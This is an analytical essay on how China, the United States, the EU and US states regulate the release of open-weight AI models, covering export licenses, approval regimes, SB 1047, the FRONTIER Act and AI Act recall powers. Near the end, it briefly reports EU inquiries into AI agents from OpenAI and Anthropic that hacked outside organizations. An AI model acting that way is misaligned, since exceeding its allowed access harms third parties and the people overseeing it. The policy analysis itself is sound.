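MOFCOM's explanation indicates that an open release counts as an export, although the announcement does not say so explicitly. The explanation lists "open-sourcing" AI technology among the technology exports that qualify for automatic licenses and other easier procedures, and open-sourcing would not need a license if it were not an export. According to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), models that are already open are outside the controls, while future open releases can get automatic licenses.

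Under the Chinese draft, a developer would need a license before publishing the weights, which would leave the controls only once they were public. An American developer, by contrast, can argue that the upload itself ends the controls. MOFCOM could therefore block a release under the draft as written, while BIS would probably have to stretch its rules to do so.

The announcement exempts technology that has entered the "public domain" through open-sourcing or academic papers. Here the phrase seems to mean only that the public can get the technology, not that nobody owns it, as it would in copyright law. 荣 treats the open version of Kimi K3 as exempt, even though Moonshot AI sets conditions for large hosting companies.

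A private modification of a public model is a harder case. Suppose a Chinese company trains Kimi K3 further on a bank's records and installs the result on the bank's servers in Dubai. The new weights are not public, and the model still has 2.8 trillion parameters. The abandoned American rule of January 2025 included an allowance for this kind of fine-tuning. MOFCOM's published answers contain no equivalent, so the company would have good reason to ask the ministry before shipping the model.

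The draft also makes it easier to publish a model for everyone than to sell it to one customer. A developer would need an ordinary license, with its two rounds of review, to install a new, unpublished 3-trillion-parameter model at that bank, but would get an automatic license to publish the same weights worldwide. The American rule had a similar gap, which fit poorly with its aim of containing dangerous capabilities. The gap makes more sense in China's draft, because one of its aims is to stop foreign companies from gaining exclusive access to Chinese technology, and a published model is available to everyone.

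### Applying the draft to real models

荣 applies the draft to four Chinese models. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, which has about 2.4 trillion parameters, exceed the parameter threshold, but their open versions are exempt because they are already public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds the threshold and is closed, so Baidu would need a license to install it on a customer's servers abroad but not to sell access to it from China. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is covered only because of its top-ten ranking, but it is exempt because DeepSeek has published the full weights.

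Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is also an open-weight model, so its published weights would be exempt whatever its size, training compute or ranking.

The draft would matter more for these models' successors. If it had been in force in July 2026, Moonshot AI would have needed a license before publishing Kimi K3 because of the model's parameter count alone. DeepSeek might have needed one for V4-Pro because of the model's ranking. Z.ai would have had to check GLM-5.3 against all three conditions.

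The top-ten condition would be the hardest to check, because outsiders usually rank a model after its release, and the developer would need the license before then. A developer with a strong model of 1 trillion parameters would have to run its own tests, guess where the model would rank, and hope that no rival release changed the ranking in the meantime. The safest course would be to apply anyway. Applying would be little trouble if licenses really are automatic, but it would bring many more models to MOFCOM's attention than the thresholds require.

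### Registration in the meantime

Most of the draft will take effect only when the ministries adopt the revised catalogue, but a temporary registration requirement has applied since October 16. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register the export on a MOFCOM website. The requirement also covers exports that were already under way on October 16. The public could comment on the draft until November 15.

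A company has to register when it transfers ownership of the technology abroad, when it licenses the technology for use abroad, or when a foreign party becomes the technology's owner or gains actual control of it. MOFCOM can add other situations by notice. Licensing for use abroad plausibly includes an open release, because the terms attached to published weights license people everywhere to use them.

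Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is covered, according to the ministry's answers in Securities Times' *《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟修订，增列三大领域40项技术* (2026). They then report the technology's exporter, recipient, destination and purpose, and the value of the deal. These reporting requirements suit a sale better than an open-weight release, because a developer publishing weights cannot name the recipients or list all the destinations, and usually charges nothing.

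The announcement requires registration but does not mention approval or a waiting period. On paper, the duty therefore resembles the notice that American programmers once had to send before publishing encryption code. In practice, it differs because MOFCOM learns of a powerful model before its release and has other ways to put pressure on a Chinese company if it objects.

Early experience suggests that registration has not delayed releases. On October 23, a week after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. The commentary defends the policy and does not name the models, but a false claim about two such prominent companies would have been easy to expose. In November, a month after the draft appeared, Moonshot AI released another open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka estimates that it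 is only about three months behind the best closed models, so one of China's strongest developers was still publishing near its best. None of these releases tested the automatic license, which will not exist until the revised catalogue takes effect.

### A turn away from open release?

The draft followed months of debate in Beijing about how much access foreigners should have to Chinese AI. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, officials began closed-door talks in June 2026 about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both open and closed. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) led the talks, and the state planning agency was involved. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

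AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that officials had discussed such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and that the talks also covered unreleased models. The same month, the Financial Times reported that MOFCOM was also consulting semiconductor companies. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), the proposals were meant to protect strategically important technology.

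The October draft is mild compared with the strictest of these options. It does not restrict foreigners' access to hosted models, and it offers open releases the easiest kind of license. Companies seem to have had some influence on this. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had changed the technical criteria for some AI entries since a draft several months earlier, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns.

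The case of Manus, a Chinese company that makes AI agents, suggests that officials were more worried about foreign buyers taking control of Chinese technology than about people downloading openly available models. According to 荣, Manus moved its headquarters and key staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and Meta agreed that December to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities investigated the purchase and prohibited it in April 2026. Manus announced in August that it would remain independent. 荣 says the case pushed China toward the new controls. The registration rules fit this account well, since one of the three situations they cover is a foreign party gaining control of Chinese technology.

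Chinese officials and the experts quoted in state media describe the draft as routine. MOFCOM calls it a normal revision that targets no particular country and leaves the vast majority of AI technologies free to export. In China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), the trade lawyer Ren Qing argues that it covers only core, foundational and advanced technologies and will not unduly disrupt cooperation with other countries. This is reassuring for most exporters but less so for people who rely on open weights, because releasing the advanced models would make the most difference.

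Yuyuan Tantian also argues that openness improves safety. Training a leading model can take tens of thousands of chips, but testing one takes far fewer, so publishing weights lets many more researchers and governments look for dangers and build safety tools. This is a fair argument for letting outsiders examine models, but a weaker one for publishing a model before anyone has examined it.

Those who see the draft as a real change in policy can point to the license requirement itself. Until now, China has not required an export license to publish a large model, though a separate filing system governs the public AI services that developers offer inside the country. Once publication needs a license, the government can make the license harder to get without writing a new law. MOFCOM promises in its explanation that exporters will "basically" get approval as soon as they file, which leaves room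 for exceptions. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports only that open-source exports "could qualify" for the easier procedures.

The evidence so far favors reading the draft as routine. It is less strict than the options officials discussed in the summer, and leading companies kept publishing models after it appeared. But this evidence mostly shows how the government behaves now, while Chinese companies still trail the best American ones and gain foreign users by giving models away. The government might choose differently if it had a lead to protect. The catalogue's history, including the July 2025 controls on battery technology, suggests that China restricts technologies once it thinks it is ahead.

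If Chinese companies release fewer open models, the controls may not be the cause, because companies may also close their models for commercial reasons, as Meta may have done with Muse Spark. Better evidence would be a developer that finished a model, applied to publish it and waited months for an answer. A delay like this might not become public, since a company that depends on the Ministry of Commerce's goodwill has little reason to announce it.

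## Requiring approval before release

An approval rule would bar a developer from releasing a model's weights, even to people in its own country, until an official body agreed. Export law, by contrast, can stop a release only because a public download crosses borders. The United States has no approval rule for AI models, although Congress has considered several similar proposals. China requires something similar for public AI services.

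Under an approval rule, a developer must wait for the regulator's permission before releasing a model, even if the regulator never replies. Other approaches let the developer publish without a reply. A registration rule only requires it to file a form first. If testing is voluntary, the developer can decline the test or ignore the result. Under a law that only punishes harm afterward, it doesn't have to ask anyone, but it publishes at its own risk.

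Some rules fall between approval and registration. A law can treat a release as approved if the regulator doesn't respond by a deadline. China's proposed automatic export licenses would formally require approval but work much like registration in practice.

### How a decision would work

Suppose an American company has trained a model with 3 trillion parameters and wants to publish the weights. No US law sets out a procedure for approving the release, but existing tests and proposed bills contain most of what such a procedure would need.

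The company would apply after training the model and before publishing it. It would submit its own test results, a description of the training data and the exact file it intends to publish. The agency would record the file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so that it could later check that the published model was the one that was tested.

Next, testers try what a hostile downloader could do, which requires either a copy of the weights or full fine-tuning access on the company's servers. An agency that takes a copy has to guard it as closely as the company does, since a theft would release the model before anyone had decided whether to allow it.

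The agency then needs a standard for deciding which models to approve. It could refuse any model above a fixed level of capability, refuse any model that adds too much to what people can already download, or weigh each model's benefits against its risks.

Who bears the burden of proof can matter as much as the standard. A biology trial with 50 novices in each group may be too small to distinguish a model that doesn't help from one that helps a great deal. That result would count against a company that has to prove its model is safe, but it would allow the release if the agency has to prove danger. Testers will often get inconclusive results like this, so the burden of proof would decide many cases.

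The agency could approve the release, refuse it, or approve it in stages, for example by giving the weights to selected laboratories for three months first. Any useful conditions have to take effect before the upload, because neither the agency nor the company could enforce limits on how strangers use the model afterward.

Finally, a company that is refused approval could appeal to a court. The refusal would have to stay in force during the appeal, because publishing the model would make the case pointless. The court would therefore need to rule quickly for the appeal to protect the developer. The best open models trail the best closed ones by only about three to eight months, so little demand would often remain for a model released after a year-long appeal.

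### From licensing proposals to SB 1047

Licensing became a serious proposal in 2023. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards for the most capable, or "frontier", models, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and enforcement, possibly through licenses. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Developers would have to test models before deployment and report incidents to keep their licenses. A Senate bill in the 2023–2024 U.S. Congress would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models.

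An early objection came from Will Duffield of the Cato Institute. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *RTFB*, Duffield called a bill proposed by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraint means stopping speech before it is published. Whether that doctrine protects model weights is a separate legal question.

California came closer to passing a law with SB 1047, which the legislature approved in August 2024. The bill would have forbidden developers to release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable mass casualties or comparable harm. Developers would not have needed official approval. They would have judged the risk themselves, following a written safety plan, and the state's attorney general could have sued those who broke the law.

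An early version of SB 1047 covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations or if it was expected to perform as well as a model trained with that much computation in 2024. *Thoughts on SB 1047* explains that the second test was meant to allow for improvements in algorithms. A developer could claim an exemption by filing its reasons for believing that a model could not cause massive harm.

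The final bill dropped the performance test and covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. At DeepSeek's cost per operation, 10^26 operations would cost about $170 million. If the price of computing had fallen by a little over 40% from that level, the bill would not have covered a model trained with that many operations, however capable it was.

Under SB 1047, responsibility for a fine-tuned model depended on how much compute and money went into the fine-tuning. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, took on a developer's duties for the result. Otherwise, the new version counted as a derivative of the original, and the original developer also had to take reasonable care that it would not cause catastrophic harm. This spared hobbyists a developer's duties but made open-weight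 developers partly responsible for other people's changes to their models.

The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down. Applying this requirement to every copy would have effectively banned open weights, because developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. Legislators therefore limited the duty to training runs, models and derivatives that the developer controlled. This made open release legally possible, but the shutdown duty then offered no protection against a published model.

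Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to large models without considering whether anyone would use them in high-risk settings or for critical decisions.

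DeepSeek-V3, released three months later, gave some support to the first objection. Its training run used a thirtieth of the bill's compute threshold and cost about an eighteenth of the bill's cost threshold. The second objection fits open weights less well, because a developer that publishes weights, unlike a company that installs a model in a hospital, can't know where people will use them. In 2025 California passed SB 53, which relies on transparency and reporting.

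### The June order and the August framework

The federal government began reviewing models before release in 2026, in an officially voluntary process. President Trump's order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, followed Anthropic's announcement that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says the order's two main parts are classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency and a period for government review before release. The order also encourages developers to give early access to "trusted partners" as well as the government, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The requested access period is a month, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

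The order says it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Critics doubt that the system is as voluntary as this suggests. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites the government's actions after the order. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models. On June 26, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad release.

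That looks much like approval. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it waited, having just seen Anthropic switch off two products. OpenAI also lacked what a formal system would normally provide, such as a published standard, a deadline and a route of appeal.

In early August the administration completed a framework for the voluntary reviews but declined to publish it. Open-weight models from US companies are reportedly exempt so far (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that companies can submit closed models, and that nothing in the framework restricts open models once developers have released them.

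The government reviews closed models but exempts open-weight ones, even though only closed models can be withdrawn after release. That is backwards if the aim is to catch dangerous models before release. The exemption makes more sense as industrial policy. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed to fear an oligopoly of closed AI companies more than Chinese competition.

### Anthropic's call for binding tests

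In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests and for government power to block unsafe releases. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe this as a reversal of the company's long-standing position. According to Quartz (2026), developers would test for help with biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control and AI-accelerated AI development. They would publish summaries, hire at least one independent evaluator and pay penalties tied to global revenue if they broke the rules. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also proposes that governments help set standards for the evaluators.

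Anthropic does not publish the weights of its main models, so rivals have reason to suspect its motives. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes the company as opposing a "blanket ban on open-weights models" and wanting safety tests for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed".

### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and several colleagues introduced on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in committee. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had called an earlier, broader House draft the best federal framework yet, but net-negative because it would override so many state laws. The FRONTIER Act would override a narrower set, mainly those on transparency,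 audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would not require developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model, but they would have to publish a report on its risks by the time they deploy it. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to register, follow a published safety plan and undergo yearly audits. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation prefers these licensed verifiers to detailed technical rules in the statute because the verifiers' methods can change as models do.

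The government would block a model through emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or deployment after finding an imminent risk that it would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show "adequate evidence" for the order. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on a new finding. Courts could intervene only once the order was final, except on constitutional questions.

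In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describe its terms.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Permission needed for every release | No | No |
| Outside evaluators | Licensed by Commerce, for the largest developers | Registered with Commerce, but able to certify themselves |
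| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it |
| Weight given to Commerce's judgment | Considerable, once an order is final | None |
| Open weights | Publication counts as deployment | No separate rule in either account |

The FRONTIER Act defines deployment to include making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, with no exception for open weights. The bill also lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification". A developer that already offered a model through an app would therefore need a new report when it published the weights, if that change called for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. It could post the report and the weights on the same day.

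To stop an open release, the Secretary would have to learn of it and act before the upload. An order issued later would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted in concert with them, which might include a hosting company working with the developer. The order would also cover fine-tuned and compressed versions, but it would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights.

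The Commerce Department could raise the 10^26-operation threshold but not lower it, even though developers need less computing every year to reach a given capability. According to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, so the emergency power would not cover them. It also would not cover an equally capable open-weight model trained below the threshold.

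The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves unclear what a new model should be compared with. It covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", which suggests that a developer could cite rival models people can already download. But it separately excludes information available from sources "other than a foundation model", which suggests that rival models do not count. Under the first reading, a regulator would compare a new release with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Under the second, the regulator would compare it with the web as it was before such models existed, and would find many more releases dangerous.

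The bill would also give developers some protection. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. The Commerce Department could no longer use an export-control letter for that purpose, though it might still try to justify one on other grounds, such as the danger that foreign militaries would use the model.

Anthropic's draft would protect developers more. Hashim reports that it would require the court to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the court would not have to consider the harm of not blocking it. If the court wrongly allowed a hosted model, it could still block it a month later, but it could not undo the release of open weights. If the developer uploaded the weights before the court ruled,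 the government's case would be largely moot.

The draft is also weaker than Anthropic's June proposal, which called for standards for evaluators. Still, after the Commerce Department's treatment of Fable and Mythos, developers have good reason to want a judge involved before an official can block their products. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the passage on state laws, which it conceded was "not precise enough".

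Senate negotiators have discussed a bill of their own. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would impose a duty to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block some releases, subject to challenge in federal court. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined others in a letter urging senators to require independent evaluation and government-set standards (ARI, 2026). The talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

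### China's filing system

Since 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and file their models with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering AI services to the public. Graylin and Rosenwasser count more than 700 filed models by the end of 2025, and argue that review before deployment can coexist with a fast-moving industry.

The number supports them on speed, but China's system checks for different dangers. Just Security explains that developers must show that their models meet the country's strict controls on content. Under TC260-003, a 2024 technical document that sets requirements for these assessments, at least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it is supposed to refuse. This kind of test suits a hosted service but reveals little about open weights, because anyone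 who downloads them can remove the refusals.

The filing rules also apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so companies and universities that develop models without offering them there are exempt. Moonshot AI must file to run a chatbot for Chinese users, but not merely to publish weights for foreigners to download. The draft export controls of October 2026 would require approval for such releases of the largest and most capable models. Neither approval process would necessarily involve fine-tuning a model to see how dangerous it could become.

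### Hard cases

A hobbyist might download an approved 70-billion-parameter model, spend an afternoon removing its refusals and upload the result. Requiring new approval for every altered model would overwhelm the agency with applications, since people have published many thousands of them. It would also add little safety if the agency had tested the original model properly, because that test should have assumed that someone would remove the refusals.

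A threshold like SB 1047's would not cover the hobbyist. Other drafts are less clear. In a model statute by the policy writer Dean Ball, anyone who fine-tunes a model becomes the developer of the new version. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run toward the total for a fine-tuned model, so a lightly altered copy of a 10^26 model may itself be a frontier model. If the hobbyist counts as having trained it, they might owe a risk report and face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The sponsors probably do not intend this. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Representative Scott Franklin says the bill covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. Commerce could resolve much of this when it writes the rules on modification.

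A university consortium might build a powerful model without a company's resources. Suppose twelve universities use public computing worth $200 million to train an open model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would have to file a risk report and incident reports but would not need audits, since they spend far less than $1 billion. Under an approval rule, they would need lawyers, security staff and months of testing, with no revenue to pay for them. The agency could test the model at public expense and let the universities share it among themselves for research in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act's definition of deployment already excludes sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it.

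An approval requirement is hardest to apply to foreign developers. Moonshot AI opened access to Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27. An American agency could have tested the hosted model during those eleven days, but it could not have fine-tuned the model without Moonshot's help, and it had no authority to stop a Chinese company from publishing the weights. The agency could instead forbid American sites to host unapproved weights. Just Security proposes a similar rule that would make access to the US market conditional on safety tests for all models, foreign or domestic. This would give Moonshot a reason to apply for approval, but the weights would remain available elsewhere.

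An agency might approve a model and learn six months later that a new fine-tuning method makes it dangerous. It could revoke the approval, order the official download removed and require hosts to stop selling access. That would cut off many users of a model as large as Kimi K3, but few users of one that fits on a laptop, since they can keep running their own copies. An agency should therefore demand more certainty before approving a small model than a large one of equal capability, but every compute threshold is designed to exempt small models.

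### Irreversibility against entrenchment

The main argument for requiring approval is that weights cannot be recalled once published, so a mistaken release is harder to correct than a mistaken delay. Other industries accept prior review for similar reasons, and Amodei compares AI with aviation and medicines.

Opponents answer that review would entrench the large closed developers. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, blames the push for controls partly on "companies seeking regulatory capture". Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees, for example by writing rules that only they can afford to follow. Sacks also argues that other countries will not follow American rules, so only American developers would slow down (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*).

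Part of the capture argument is that a fixed review cost adds proportionally more to cheaper training runs. If a review costs $5 million, it adds 3% to the cost of a $170 million training run but 90% to the cost of one as cheap as DeepSeek-V3's. Delay could also affect developers unequally. Raschka puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models, and a 90-day review would nearly double that gap if the closed models had already completed their reviews. Supporters of approval would count those 90 days as a benefit, because defenders could use them to fix flaws.

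Open-weight developers would be at a disadvantage even if the officials were fair. Meta could release Muse Spark despite its possible usefulness for weapons because monitoring and refusals reduced the risk. A developer that publishes weights can't monitor how they are used, so it would fail the same test more often. This would reflect a real difference in risk rather than regulatory capture, but a neutral standard could still leave the market to closed developers. An agency that counted only risks would never have to consider that effect. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would have to weigh a model's expected benefits as well.

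Supporters fairly reply that lawmakers can reduce the burden of review by limiting it to a few models, paying for the tests, and approving models automatically if the reviewer misses a short deadline. Lawmakers can also keep competitors off the body that decides on approval. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry self-regulator supervised by government. Open-weight developers would have reason to distrust it, but prior review doesn't require that design. The evidence of regulatory capture so far is mixed. Anthropic has lobbied for testing, but the voluntary system that Washington built reviews closed models and exempts open ones.

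The objection about foreign developers is harder to answer. China reviews models too, but its existing filing system mostly concerns content, and the draft export rules would make licenses for open releases nearly automatic. If a Chinese company is about to publish an equally capable model, delaying an American one for two months protects almost nobody. Because a release can't be undone, there is a strong case for testing a model and making its developer wait for the result when the model would be clearly more dangerous than anything people can already download, but a much weaker case when it only matches what is already public.

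## Duties and incentives short of approval

Most rules now in force on AI models let a developer publish whenever it likes, as long as it tests the model, writes certain documents and reports serious incidents. Some proposals would make developers pay for harm or reward them for careful releases. All of these burden developers less than approval does, but a developer willing to accept the consequences can still publish.

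### What the EU excuses open models from

The EU's AI Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model four basic duties, listed on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. The provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give documentation to companies that build products on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

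Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties. Those based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. They still need the copyright policy and the summary because publishing a model does not necessarily reveal much about its training data, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain.

To qualify, a developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. It can't charge for the model, and its terms must let anyone use, change and share the model. Under the guidelines, a ban on commercial use disqualifies a model, and so does a requirement that businesses above a certain size get separate permission. Narrow restrictions on dangerous uses are acceptable. Moonshot AI's terms for Kimi K3 would probably fail this test, because large hosting companies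 need a separate agreement.

The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. Kimi K3 would pass the compute threshold at which that risk is presumed after training on about 16 trillion tokens, only slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 used. Moonshot AI would therefore probably have to meet all the duties, whatever terms it released the model under, and the exemption mainly helps developers of smaller models.

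The provider of an open-weight model has to do nearly all of the systemic-risk work, such as evaluating the model and reducing its risks, before release. Protecting the weights against theft is pointless once anyone can download them. The provider also can't add a filter when it discovers a new danger, as the developer of a hosted model can, so it has to build protections into the weights or hold the model back. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice helps providers show that they comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, it acknowledges that monitoring released models is hard and emphasizes safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model.

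The Commission treats someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the change is large, partly because the original developer could not reasonably foresee how such a change would affect the risks. That reasoning suggests the original developer should foresee smaller changes, such as a user removing the model's refusals. If so, a risk assessment that assumes the refusals will stay in place is inadequate, although the guidelines don't include this conclusion.

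Two provisions weaken these duties. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply. A developer that first supplies a model outside the EU can avoid being treated as its provider by clearly excluding distribution and use in the EU. Whoever builds the model into a product for Europeans then takes on the provider's duties. An open-weight developer might exclude Europe in its terms and block European downloads, but copies of the model would still reach Europe.

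### Recalling a model that people have downloaded

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, request corrective measures and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

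Draft procedural rules would let the European Commission specify what access it needs for an evaluation, which could include access to a model's weights (Digital Watch, *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*). This power matters most before release, because the Commission can download open weights afterward. Staffing may limit evaluations more than access does. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 people in July.

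The Commission's most drastic power is in Article 93. It may request that a provider restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it (European Commission, *Article 93*). A provider that refuses risks a fine. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier reminded companies in September that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

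The law defines a recall only for AI systems, meaning finished products, not for the models inside them. Under the definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a recall is any measure "aiming to achieve" the return of a system to its provider, or its shutdown. Suppose the Commission asked Moonshot AI to recall Kimi K3 and the company cooperated fully:

| Where the model is | What Moonshot AI could do |
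|---|---|
| Its own app and programming interface | Switch off access for Europeans |
| The official download page | Delete the files or block European visitors |
| Large independent hosts | Perhaps end their separate agreements |
| Smaller hosts and republished copies | Ask for removal |
| Private copies | Ask people to delete them |

A recall only has to aim at removing copies, so a public notice asking people to delete theirs might satisfy the law even if few did. Moonshot AI's strongest leverage over independent hosts would be the power to end their agreements, but the terms that give it this power probably also disqualify Kimi K3 from the open-source exemption. A developer with fully open terms would have no such agreements to end.

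The request would not bind hosts, since the guidelines treat the developer that uploads a model as its provider, not the website that stores it. Italy faced a similar limit in 2025, when it banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours but the weights stayed freely downloadable. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, recounts the ban and concludes that Europe should put duties on the platforms that distribute models.

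Article 93 could therefore stop a developer from distributing a dangerous model further and cut off many people who depend on its service, but it could not retrieve copies already downloaded. The Commission has not yet shown how it would use this power on open-weight models. Its first enforcement inquiries concern OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents hacked outside organizations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November the Commission was still asking the two companies for details (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

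The EU amended the AI Act shortly before these powers began. The Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It also put the Commission's AI Office in sole charge of products that a company builds on its own model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). The official text shows no changes to the open-source exemption in Article 53 or the recall power in Article 93.

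### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws that let developers decide whether to release a model but require them to explain how they manage risks. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027.

In California and New York, any developer above the 10^26-operation threshold must publish a short report by the time it deploys its model, and must report critical safety incidents. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish and follow a "framework" for managing catastrophic risks, and summarize its risk assessments. AGORA's archived copy of the California law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify, so publishing weights counts.

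The short report covers topics such as the model's languages and intended uses, so a developer with $400 million in revenue could publish dangerous weights without disclosing any test results. It still could not make false statements about catastrophic risk.

The framework matters more because the company has to comply with it. If a large developer promises not to publish models above a certain level of biological capability and then publishes one, it breaks the law. But the law doesn't discourage weak promises, because the company chooses the level and can change its promise as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

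Other duties shrink once the weights are public. The framework must explain how the company secures "unreleased" weights, so that duty ends once they are released. Developers must report unauthorized access to weights, or unauthorized changes to them, that leads to death or injury, but a downloader's changes are authorized if the developer's terms allow them. Developers must still report catastrophic harm, but only once they discover it, and they have no logs of private use. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, acknowledged this problem when she signed the RAISE Act, writing in a memo that a report on a model changed by an unaffiliated third party may describe the limits of the developer's knowledge (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

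The California and New York laws differ mainly in their deadlines, penalties and treatment of universities. The table draws on Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
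| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million at first, $3 million for later violations |
| Academic research at universities | Covered | Exempt |
| Registration | None | Large developers, every two years |

New York would therefore exempt a group of universities that trained an open model above the threshold. California might treat the group as a large developer, because its revenue test is not limited to companies and many universities take in more than $500 million a year.

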